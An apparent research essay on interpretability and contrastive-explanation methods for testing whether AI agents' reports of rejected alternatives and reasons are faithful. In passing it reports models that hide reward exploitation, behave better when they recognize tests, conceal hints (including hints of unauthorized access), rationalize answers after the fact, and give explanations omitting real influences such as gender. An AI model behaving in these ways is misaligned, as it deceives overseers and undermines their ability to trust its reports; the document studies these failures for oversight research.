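Training doesn't test it either. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the reconstructor needs a description that identifies the activation, but the description needn't be right about what the activation does. Suppose the verbalizer writes, "the shared configuration file, which the model is thinking of editing". Mentioning the file may be enough to recover most of the activation, in which case "the shared configuration file, which the model has no intention of editing" could score about as well.

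False claims are common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of them in descriptions of what the model had been reading, and the rate stayed roughly flat during training. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several positions were more often true. But the researchers could check only claims about the text, not claims about the model, such as "the model considered editing the file". In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) limited the growth of false claims in three families of open models by training the verbalizer on the whole range of activations that would fit a description, instead of on a single reconstruction.

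### An echo, a neighbour or an option

The agent has read the shared file, so a researcher can probably recover the file's name from the agent's activations whether or not the agent thought of changing the file. The user may also have written "leave the shared file alone". In the lens experiments, telling a model to ignore a concept made the concept appear more often than saying nothing about it. Just mentioning a concept could have almost as much effect as telling the model to concentrate on it.

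One control for echoes is to keep the text the same and change the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used three versions of each of four base models, one trained to conceal the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". The three versions received identical prompts, and the descriptions named the right secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. A verbalizer that only rewrote the prompt could not have produced three different words from the same prompt.

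An alternative can also appear in a reading just because it resembles the answer. When the researchers asked a model to count silently the characters in each line of a passage, the lens showed "forty" for a line of 40, with 39, 41 and 43 nearby. This is no reason to think the model considered answering 41. Nearby numbers probably have similar representations, so a strong "forty" makes its neighbours rank higher too. Similarity might also explain why the shared configuration file appears when the agent is about to edit the service's own configuration file. A researcher could check by adding a third file with a similar name but no timeout setting. If it ranks as high as the shared file, similarity is enough to explain the reading.

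A reading that passes these checks may still show only that the model represents a fact, such as "the timeout is also set in the shared file". The condition for presence requires that the model represent making the change. A positive result in the path-finding problems or the paired mazes would not settle whether it does, because a model can encode the fact that a route reaches the goal without treating the route as a possible action.

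To separate the two, a researcher could train a probe to distinguish runs in which the agent later edits a shared file from runs in which it reads the same file only to answer a question about it. The comparison runs should also include some in which the agent edits other files, or the probe may detect only that some edit is coming. If the probe responds shortly before the agent edits the service's own file, that is much better evidence that editing the shared file was an option than finding the file's name. If the probe doesn't respond, that is weaker evidence that it wasn't an option, because an option rejected early may never reach the state that precedes an actual edit.

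None of this shows that the state affected the choice. In one lens experiment, "Spanish" appeared while a model was continuing a Spanish passage, but when the researchers replaced it with "French", the model carried on in Spanish.

### What a failed search shows

A search that finds no sign of the edit shows, by itself, only that this instrument did not detect it at this layer and position. The choice of layer alone can decide the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it does so. An autoencoder that read a layer just before the middle of the model produced descriptions that mentioned the scoring system, but one that read a layer two-thirds of the way through did not.

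These readers can even miss something the model has written down. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the descriptions of activations right next to those words did not mention the suspicion.

Rejected options may be especially hard to find. In another lens experiment, a model had to decide whether to repeat its last choice or switch. The prompt named both strategies, but only the one that suited the situation appeared strongly in the lens. This is good evidence that the lens results were not simply echoing the prompt, but they provide little evidence of whether the model considered the other strategy. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, built activations by adding and subtracting words, as in "king" minus "man"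 plus "woman". The descriptions mostly named the target of the analogy and rarely the subtracted word. If a model rejects an option by suppressing the state that represents it, a description of what remains may also omit that option. The search should then include earlier layers and positions, before the suppression took effect.

How much a failed search should change our minds depends on how often the method detects options that are present. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that the agent represented the edit, and the method gives a false alarm in 5% of runs where the option is absent. If the method detects 80% of options that are present, a failed search lowers the probability to about 17%. If the method detects only 30%, a failed search lowers it to about 42%.

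Researchers can't easily measure how often a probe detects rejected options, because they seldom know for certain that the model represented one. They can more easily test the probe on the option the model chose, as Sion did, but a probe that finds chosen options may still miss many rejected ones.

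## Testing whether the alternative competed and lost

A researcher may find that a state representing an edit to the shared file was active before the agent settled on a different edit. Even so, the agent may never have been close to editing the shared file. To find out, the researcher has to make the chosen edit unavailable and see what the agent does instead.

### Suppress, freeze, remove, strengthen

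Let A be the edit to the service's own file, B the edit to the shared file, and C asking the user. The test has four steps:

1. Suppress the state for A before the commitment point, let the agent continue, and record how often it chooses B.
2. Repeat this while holding the state for B at the values it had in the original run.
3. Repeat it again with the state for B removed.
4. Leave A alone and strengthen the state for B, once before the commitment point and once after it.

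If the agent chooses B in step 1, step 2 shows whether B was already active in the original run or became active only because A was removed, as with networks 1 and 2 in the constructed example. If the agent still chooses B with the state frozen, that supports the claim that B competed. If it chooses B only without the freeze, B was too weak in the original run to have won, and the claim is probably false.

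Step 3 checks that the researcher has found the right state. With A and B both gone, the agent should choose C. If it still chooses B, either the state has a different function or the model also represents B somewhere else.

If the agent skips B and chooses C in step 1, a strong objection to B may be the reason, and the researcher has to remove that objection instead of A.

Step 4 helps test the claim that B lost. A modest push towards B should often change the choice before the commitment point and mostly fail after it. If it works equally well at both times, the commitment point is in the wrong place or the push is strong enough to override any preference. A successful push is therefore only weak evidence that B competed. It helps to compare the push needed for B with the push needed for an option the agent had no reason to think of, such as raising the timeout in an unrelated service.

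At every step, the researcher should record probabilities as well as choices, and repeat the intervention with a random direction of the same size. A rise in B's probability from 5% to 30% is informative even if C is now the most likely choice, unless the random direction produces the same rise.

The freeze should cover the state for B and leave everything that depends on it free to respond. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" before it can write "accountant". They found features for the coming noun, and multiplying these by five in cases where the model had wrongly written "a" made "an" much more likely. When they froze all the model's other features during the intervention, the effect was far weaker, and the boost hurt as often as it helped. The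 noun features evidently work in part through other features, including some for saying "a" or "an". A researcher who froze everything except A would cut off similar routes from B to the output, and B would lose even if it had been live.

### A diagnosis and its rival

Lindsey and colleagues did something close to step 1 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to name one other symptom to ask about, and it chose visual disturbances. These are a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that involves high blood pressure.

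Features for preeclampsia were active although the word was not in the prompt. Pregnancy features contributed most to activating them, followed by blood pressure features. Features for disorders of the biliary system, which carries bile from the liver, were active at the same time. When the researchers inhibited the preeclampsia features, those for other symptoms of the condition also switched off, and the model became most likely to ask about decreased appetite, a common symptom of biliary disease.

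This fits network 1 best of the three constructed networks. In network 3, the rival could never have won, so the model would have fallen back on some unrelated question. In network 2, the rival would have been inactive until the researchers removed the leader, but the biliary features were already active in the original run.

It is still possible that the biliary features were too weak to affect the model's question at first, and grew only once the preeclampsia features were inhibited. Researchers could settle this by holding the biliary features at their original level during the inhibition. If the model still asked about appetite, the biliary diagnosis was already a competing alternative before the inhibition.

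Lindsey and colleagues' method already includes part of such a freeze. They apply each intervention up to a chosen layer and clamp the activations before it, so knock-on effects can begin only after that layer. Any biliary features after that layer could still become more active.

Suppressing the biliary features as well would be just as useful. Loss of appetite is a sensible thing to ask any patient with nausea and abdominal pain about, so it may be the model's default question. If the model still asked about it with both diagnoses suppressed, the change of question would not be evidence that biliary disease had competed.

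Freezing features can also keep the test from wrongly rejecting a true report. In another of their cases, a woman developed a sudden, severe headache at the gym, and Haiku suggested asking about neck stiffness. The leading diagnosis was a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. Features for meningitis were also active, and they got part of their input from the hemorrhage features. Suppressing the hemorrhage features would therefore weaken the meningitis features too, and meningitis might fail to take over only because the test had removed that input. Freezing the meningitis features would keep them from weakening, so the test could show whether meningitis takes over.

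Two alternatives can also lead to the same output. Haiku asked a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles about chest pain. Features for both heart failure and acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) favoured that question. Suppressing one diagnosis might not change the question, because the other would still support it. The test therefore needs an outcome that only B would produce. The coding agent's two edits work for this test because they change different files.

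The same paper contains a clearer example of competition. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku did not recognize the name and declined to answer. Features related to sport promoted naming one, but a parallel group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. The researchers then activated features that normally signal a known answer and inhibit the refusal, and the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Naming a sport had therefore competed with declining, but this gives no reason to think that chess in particular had. Haiku would probably have been claiming too much if it had reported that it considered answering "chess". The researchers also had to activate the features well beyond their usual levels, which suggests that they had found only part of the mechanism.

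### Rhymes planned in advance

In the poem whose first line ends in "grab it", the original rhyming line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the last word to "habit" and replaced the comparison introduced by "like" with wording that suited the new ending.

This is somewhat better evidence of a live alternative than the question about appetite, because few lines end in "habit" by default. But "habit" is the other obvious rhyme for "grab it", so the model might have arrived at it only after "rabbit" was removed. Lindsey and colleagues did not hold the "habit" features fixed.

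They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One of those poems began with a line ending in "light". The model had no reason to consider "green" as a rhyme for "light", yet it ended its line with "green". So strengthening an option cannot show that the model was already considering it.

In the poem about the rabbit, the intervention worked only at the line break. Several groups have since looked for the same pattern in open models. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They used pairs of first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied the activation at the line break from one run into the other and checked whether the second line then rhymed with the word from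 the run they had copied from.

Replacing the activations at the line break in the single best layer changed the rhyme in 63% of Gemma-3-27B's completions. Replacing them in every layer at once changed it in 67%, compared with at most 7% in the other 13 models. Probes could still read the coming rhyme from the line break in the largest model of each family. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B had the information there but took the rhyme from the last word of the first line. In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme depended on that word until around layer 30 and on the line break after that, and five attention heads (the parallel units in an attention layer) accounted for about 90% of the effect.

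*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with steering. Across 23 models, steering at the last word of the first line could change the rhyme. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. When Gemma 2 9B was heading for a rhyme with "wing", it wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

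Hanna and Ameisen also tested couplets and found that their Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme ahead of time but rarely shaped the line to lead up to it. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found no plan at the line break in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Strengthening a rhyme word there made it the *first* word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples but did not change the rhyme. Even replacing the whole activation at the line break, in every layer, changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention.

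Jacopin's interventions worked at the last token before the rhyme. Random features also had most effect on the next word there, so the place where an intervention works best may be the place with the shortest route to the output. The size of the effect, compared with that of a random feature, is better evidence about the option. Random features usually had a far smaller effect. In the two models that responded strongly, the real feature raised its word to a probability of 0.48 or 0.85, while no random feature raised its own word above 0.003.

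"Habit" is the only losing rhyme examined in all this work. The follow-ups swapped in rhymes from other poems, which shows where a model stores the winning rhyme. Step 1 depends on knowing that position, because suppressing A at a position the model does not use will change nothing, and every alternative will then look as if it never competed.

### An agent that drops unworkable plans

It is easier to see options come and go in a much simpler system, a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes around a grid and onto targets, but cannot pull them. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that is not a language model and that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of what its moves would do. Its internal state has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers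 in each of three layers for every square, and it updates this state three times before each move.

The researchers trained probes to read, from the numbers for a single square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also output "never". When drawn as arrows on the board, the readings usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with gaps. The readings became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five moves at the start, which gave it 15 more updates. The agent seemed to be improving its plan while it waited.

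In some levels, the arrows first traced a short route that could not work, then disappeared from it and formed a longer one. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can happen in a Sokoban network. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps. Another route can then form.

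Bush and colleagues tested whether these plans control behaviour by adding a probe's direction to the state of a square:

g′ = g + w_k

Here g is the state of the square, and w_k is the direction for a reading k, such as "never" or "left". They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. They added the "never" direction along the short route and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. The table gives the share of levels the agent then solved by the long route, both with these directions and with directions from untrained probes.

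| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The plans clearly affect what the agent does. The random directions succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can divert the agent.

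The experiment suppressed one route and promoted the other at the same time, so it doesn't show that the agent was already considering the long route. To test that, a researcher would suppress only the short route and freeze the state of the squares on the long route at its original values. If the agent still took the long route, it had already planned it to some extent. If it took the long route only when those values weren't frozen, it had worked that route out after losing the short one, which such an agent can evidently do.

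### When the choice is settled

The four steps require a commitment point. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* measured one for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved around a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At up to 80 points in its reasoning before each move, the researchers used forced answering to see whether it preferred up, down, left or right. If â_k is the action it preferred at point k, the commitment point is

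k* = min { k : â_j = â_k for all j ≥ k }

or the earliest point after which the preferred action never changes.

Across 1,276 decisions, the median commitment point came 49% of the way through the reasoning. In 753 of them the text also stated an explicit final choice, and the preference had almost always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens. A sentence such as "I'll edit the service's own file" is therefore a poor guide to when an agent chose, and an intervention just before it may come too late to affect the choice.

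The model's preferred action changed six times on average before settling. This is among the best evidence that a language model's alternatives really compete. If "up" was ahead for a while but the model finally moved right, it would have moved up if it had had to act at that point.

Some of these early leads, however, may have come from the model's tendency to produce certain words. In decisions that ended in a move to the right, the model gave "right" an average probability of 0.66 before it had written any reasoning. The figure for decisions that ended in "up" or "down" was only 0.14. The evidence that an option competed and lost is more convincing if its probability rises as the model works through the problem and then falls.

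Researchers can also identify the commitment point only in hindsight. Even when the eventual action had a probability above 0.9, the preference changed at least once more in about 9% of cases. To intervene at that point, a researcher has to record the whole run, find the point, and then return to it.

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) followed a choice token by token. In their main example, Llama-3.2 3B had to work out the profit or loss on a book sold for 25.75, given that selling it for 27.50 would make a 10% profit. The model correctly found that the book had cost 25.00, which makes the answer a 3% profit. It then wrote that it would calculate the *loss*, and answered "3% loss".

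At each token, the researchers sampled many continuations to estimate how likely each final answer was. They also steered the model towards "3% profit" from that token onwards. Steering worked fairly well until token 114, the word "loss", but almost never worked afterwards. Across positions, steering success correlated (0.57, both on a logarithmic scale) with the probability that the model would have given that answer without steering.

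Step 4 predicts this pattern for an alternative that was live and then lost. The pattern also shows that an alternative may lose for reasons that have little to do with its merits. The model might have sampled a word other than "loss" at token 114, and it could then still easily have reached the correct answer. Once "loss" was in the text, later steps had access to it, and the steering could not remove it.

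Zur and colleagues also checked whether the model's activations contain more information about the possible answers than the text does. They trained one probe on Llama's activations to predict the probabilities of Llama's final answers, and another to predict the same probabilities from Gemma-2 2B's activations on the same text. The Llama probe had an error of 0.11 and the Gemma probe 0.19, where 0 is perfect. Always predicting the most common answer gave 0.85. Most of the information was therefore available from the text, but Llama's activations seem to add some. Part of the gap may arise because Gemma is a different and smaller model.

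It is much easier to get a model to choose an alternative by editing its reasoning text than by editing its activations. Besides inserting the runner-up into the reasoning, *The belief-action gap* combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another. The model then gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that matched the reasoning from the other decision, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the action that suited its actual position. Adding a direction associated with an action to the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. Replacing the entire state of those tokens with one from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases.

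One likely explanation is that the model could still read the rest of the reasoning, which had a median length of 1,480 tokens. An activation edit that fails to bring B back is therefore weak evidence against B having competed. The same method should first succeed where B is known to be competing, for example at a point where forcing the model to answer shows B narrowly behind.

A push can also come too late in the processing of a single token, because a model may settle a choice in its middle layers. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) injected a contrary rhyme feature into layers 23 to 25 of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, after an earlier intervention had set the rhyme. The late push did not change the result, even at twice the strength of the first. Jacopin acknowledges that this may be a general property of such networks, in which later layers tend to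 refine a strong preference and seldom reverse it. A useful control would apply the same late push in a run where the model had not yet formed a preference.

The opposite mistake is to intervene on the winner before the model uses it. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied four-option multiple-choice questions in two small models. A probe at the end of each option could predict fairly well whether that option was correct, and the winner's position could be decoded as soon as the model had read the whole list. But patching that winner signal had almost no effect until the last token before the answer. Patching the scores of the individual options worked earlier, recovering 75% to 87% of the effect in Llama-3.2-3B and 38% to 45% in Qwen3-8B when the researchers matched options by letter. For options in a list, lowering the winner's own score may therefore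 suppress it better than editing the signal that marks which option won.

### Three ways of not being chosen

An option can lose when the model compares its options, fade before that comparison, or never be in contention. The agent makes the same edit in each case and could write the same report. The table shows the expected choice under each intervention. "Freeze B" means holding B's state at the value it had during the comparison, and the last column shows the expected choice when B's state from earlier in the run is restored. The table assumes that no objection is strong enough by itself to put B below C.

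| | Suppress A | Suppress A, freeze B | Suppress A, remove B | Suppress A, restore early B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaten in competition | B | B | C | B |
| Faded before comparison | Usually C | C | C | B |
| Never in contention | C, or B if the model comes up with it afresh | C | C | C |

An action that gpt-oss-20b preferred halfway through its reasoning and then dropped is a good candidate for an alternative that lost to another option. If the coding agent's edit to the shared file followed this pattern, the model would have represented the edit, and the edit would have competed and lost. The model's stated reason for rejecting the edit would still need a separate test.

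The blocked routes in Sokoban are examples of fading. By the time the agent moves, its state may no longer represent the short route. Whether a faded option was *rejected* depends on why it faded. If the option of editing the shared file was suppressed because other services use that file, the agent's report can be entirely true, as in the earlier example of inhibition. But if the option lapsed as the agent went on to read other files, the agent thought of the edit and never turned it down, so "considered but rejected" would be wrong.

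The meningitis features in the headache case may belong to an option that never competed. They were active, but no experiment has shown that they could have changed the model's question. Similarly, a coding agent that has just read the shared file could have an active state for editing it that no later step uses. The agent could then accurately report that it represented the edit, but not that the edit competed or lost.

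## Testing whether the stated reason made the difference

Even if a researcher has shown that the agent considered editing the shared file and rejected that option, the agent may have rejected it for a reason other than the one it gave. To test "because other services use it", the researcher has to change that fact and see whether the agent would then have chosen to edit the shared file.

### Moving the choice towards the named alternative

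The agent abandoning its original choice isn't enough to show that the stated reason made the difference. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of editing the service's own file, a 24% chance of editing the shared file and a 16% chance of asking the user. The table shows three ways these probabilities could change when a researcher removes a factor R, depending on how R had affected the choice.

| | Own file | Shared file | Ask the user |
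|---|---|---|---|
| R still in place | 60% | 24% | 16% |
| Removed, after counting against the shared file | 31% | 61% | 8% |
| Removed, after counting for the own file | 20% | 48% | 32% |
| Removed, after counting against asking | 30% | 12% | 58% |

The user's remark that the change is urgent might make the agent less likely to ask. Without the remark, the agent usually asks, so the remark explains why it edited a file instead. But the agent is 0.4 times as likely to edit the shared file as the service's own file, with or without the remark. If the agent reports that it rejected the shared file because the change was urgent, the report is false, even though the urgency helped cause the edit.

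The researcher should therefore measure the change in the odds between the foil B and the fact A:

D = ln [P′(B) / P′(A)] − ln [P(B) / P(A)]

where P gives the probabilities with R in place and P′ those after the change. For the urgency, D is 0. For a factor that counted against the shared file, as in the table, it is about 1.6. A positive D means that R favoured A over B, and R was decisive if B also becomes more probable than A.

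*Why this and not that?* (2025), a logical analysis of contrastive explanation, has the same requirement. In one of its definitions, an explanation of why A and not B consists of a fact about the actual case, a replacement for that fact, and a background that stays the same. Combined with the background, the fact must guarantee A and not B, and the replacement must guarantee B and not A. A replacement that makes the agent ask the user would fail because it removes A without producing B.

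*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to programs that have explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Its explanations leave out many factors behind both fact and foil, such as the user's wish for a longer timeout. If the question doesn't name a foil, the method combines the explanations for every valid foil. By that rule, urgency is a correct answer to "why did you edit that file?" A researcher should therefore fix the foil before the experiment, or almost anything that influenced the choice could count as the reason.

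### Changing the reason in the prompt

The researcher could make the other services load a copy of the shared file under a different name. The project would keep the same number of services and almost the same text, but only one service would still use the original file. As a control, the researcher could make the same kind of change to a file unrelated to timeouts.

Rastogi ran a test of this kind on rejected candidates. One was *The Hole in the Wall*, the film that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had ruled out over the missing detail about the director's death. Rastogi adapted a sentence from another film's profile to say that the director of *The Hole in the Wall* had died in 2010, added it to the film's own profile and asked again. The model now chose *The Hole in the Wall*. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence about a Chilean football season, the model kept its original answer. The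 stated reason seems to have mattered, though it was a poor one, since the question asked about two other films.

In the main four-candidate run, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered about 380 such items. In 25 of them, the model switched to the rejected candidate after the missing fact but not after the irrelevant sentence. In 7, it switched only after the irrelevant sentence. The difference was statistically significant, but it did not replicate clearly with three other models. It was also smaller, and not significant, in the one-third of items where the two sentences were most similar in fluency.

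Among 594 items that asked about the order of dates, supplying the missing date made the model switch to the rejected candidate only 59 times. This doesn't show that the stated reasons were false in the other items, because the new date may not have favored the rejected candidate. For example, if a question asks who died later, learning that the rejected candidate died in 1950 may only confirm that the other person died later. Where Rastogi could compare the dates, the added date made the rejected candidate the right answer in only six cases, and the model switched in one of those. A better test would choose a value that should make the rejected option win.

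In the run with six candidates, the irrelevant sentence changed the model's choice in 36 items when it was in the rejected rival's profile, but in only 9 when it was in the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned. Almost any change to a runner-up's profile may sometimes put that candidate ahead. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, a researcher could attribute that effect to the stated reason.

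Even identifying the model's choice was error-prone, because a report of a rejected alternative names both options. An early version of Rastogi's scoring program recorded the rejected option as the model's choice in 17.1% of the responses that could be checked. That error would have made six comparisons significant instead of four.

A change to the prompt affects everything the model works out from it. If the researcher changes the prompt so that no other service uses the shared file, the agent may think of editing the file when it hadn't before, or may notice a different objection. The researcher can't hold the state for the shared file at its original value by changing the text.

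### Changing the reason inside the model

The other method is to change the model's internal representation of the reason without changing the prompt. The researcher can then hold fixed the model's representations of the shared file and any other reasons they have located. This method is also useful when the model inferred the reason, since the prompt may contain no sentence to delete.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in September 2025, describes an experiment of this kind. The model often recognized that a scenario was artificial, so the researchers tested whether this explained its good behaviour. When they inhibited internal directions related to being evaluated, the model became more likely to misbehave in some tests. The size of the effect depended on the scenario and the direction they inhibited.

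The model mostly became more willing to follow harmful instructions or go along with leading scenarios. The experiment is some evidence that the model refused because it recognized a test. It is much weaker evidence that this recognition explains why the model did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

An internal change can also affect more than the researcher intended. A direction for "this is a test" may overlap with one for fiction or caution, and a large change can push the model outside its normal range. The evidence is stronger when the prompt change and the internal change have the same effect. If only the prompt change works, the model may store the reason in a second place that the internal change missed. If only the internal change works, the researcher may have found a direction that makes the model more likely to choose the shared file whatever the reason, so a matched control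 is necessary here too.

### Measuring what explanations leave out

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, changed prompts to compare the influences that models cite with those that affect their answers. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age and skills but never gender.

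For larger sets of questions, another model, GPT-4o, listed the concepts in each question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrote the question with one concept changed or removed. The effect of a concept is the average difference between the model's answers before and after these edits, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P′ ‖ P) = Σ P′(y) ln [P′(y) / P(y)]

where y runs over the possible answers. The researchers then counted how often the explanations presented each concept as an influence. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these rates and the measured effects, so it is high when explanations mostly cite the concepts that matter.

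Fifty answers per question give noisy estimates, so they fitted one Bayesian hierarchical model to all the questions together. It assumes that concepts of the same kind, such as those about social identity, have effects of similar size, but lets the direction vary between questions. Evidence that gender matters in many questions then helps to estimate its effect in any one of them.

On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. All the estimates were uncertain. GPT-4o's score on the bias questions, for example, had a 90% interval from 0.24 to 0.86. These models are also far behind current ones, so the individual cases are more useful than the averages.

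One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asked for help with measurements, and the model had to say who was "generally incompetent". All three models almost always answered that this was undetermined. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o explained that the question was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the details about the men's wealth, both often named the man who had asked for help. Wealth had an effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o's answers, but its explanations never mentioned wealth. They always mentioned what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught the models to avoid judgements when social identity was involved.

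In a medical question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to choose a long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and showed signs of anorexia. In its explanations, it almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10. It never cited her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect, 0.32.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the answers changed but not which answer gained. In the coding example, removing the urgency gives an effect of 0.46, even though the urgency had no bearing on the choice between the files. Removing a factor that counted against the shared file gives a smaller effect of 0.31. To test a report about a rejected option, researchers could calculate D from the same kind of answers.

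### Models trained to have known preferences

Researchers can also train preferences into a model and then ask it to describe them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each decision-maker compared pairs of options on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and chose the one with the higher weighted total. Every attribute had a random weight from −100 to 100. The training examples included the choices but not the weights.

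The models learned the preferences well. The weights the researchers inferred from the models' later choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The table shows the correlation between these answers and the weights inferred from the models' choices.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
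|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training in accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The low correlations for the original models mean that common sense about condos can't explain the result. The training in reporting and the test used different decision-makers. Training also improved reports of preferences the researchers had not instilled, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The reports were informative but far from exact, since a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the weights.

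A model could report its weights perfectly and still give the wrong reason for rejecting a particular condo. The choice of option a over option b depends on the margin

M = Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of attribute i, and aᵢ and bᵢ are its values for the two options. If the condos have the same floor area, area contributes nothing to the margin, however much Macbeth cares about it. Plunkett and colleagues asked about weights, not about why the model had turned down a specific option. They also did not establish whether the models were examining the process that made the choices, or had learned to describe their preferences as a side effect of training.

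### Hint-based tests

Many earlier tests looked for influences that a model's explanation omitted. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues designed questions to bias models' answers and found explanations that didn't mention the bias. In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran the hint experiments, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 usually didn't acknowledge the hint. Some hints included a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged these in 41% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 19%, according to Anthropic. Reasoning that omitted a hint was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

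Later that year, the Sonnet 4.5 card called the results of these tests "not meaningful" because recent models no longer regularly showed the subtle misbehaviour the tests relied on. A month later, Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* called the tests "unworkable" on recent, relatively well-aligned models.

In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, a 2026 replication, Dhoot found that 11 models from six families still followed simple hints without acknowledging them at well above the baseline rate. They followed hints that required calculation at close to the baseline rate. Dhoot quotes Claude Opus 4.8 writing that the answer should be A, and then, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D."

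Dhoot separates how often a model follows hints from how often it conceals the ones it follows. Researchers have few cases to examine when a model rarely follows hints, but the model may still conceal the hint in most of those cases. Anthropic was right that the tests had become less informative for its models, but "not meaningful" was too strong.

Hint tests provide little evidence about whether the reasons a model does give are true. Zaman and Srivastava argue that reasoning that omits a hint may just be incomplete, and according to *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, it is often not purely an after-the-fact justification. The hint and the stated reason may both have influenced the answer. To test whether the reason did, a researcher can change it and leave the hint in place. If the odds between the two answers don't change, there is no evidence that the reason contributed.

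### More than one reason

Changing one factor at a time can give the wrong result when two factors matter. In the earlier example, other services used the shared file (R), and the user had also asked for the service's own file by name (S). The table shows whether the agent should edit the service's own file (A) or the shared one (B) after each change.

| | Both in place | Remove R | Remove S | Remove both |
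|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either reason is enough | A | A | A | B |
| Both are needed | A | B | B | B |
| Only R matters | A | B | A | B |
| Neither matters | A | A | A | A |

If the researcher removes only the stated reason, R, and the agent still chooses A, then R and the other reason, S, may each have been enough alone, or neither may have mattered. The researcher has to remove both to tell these cases apart. If removing R changes the choice, the researcher still has to remove S separately to find out whether R was enough alone. Removing both reasons changes more of the prompt, so it needs a larger matched control.

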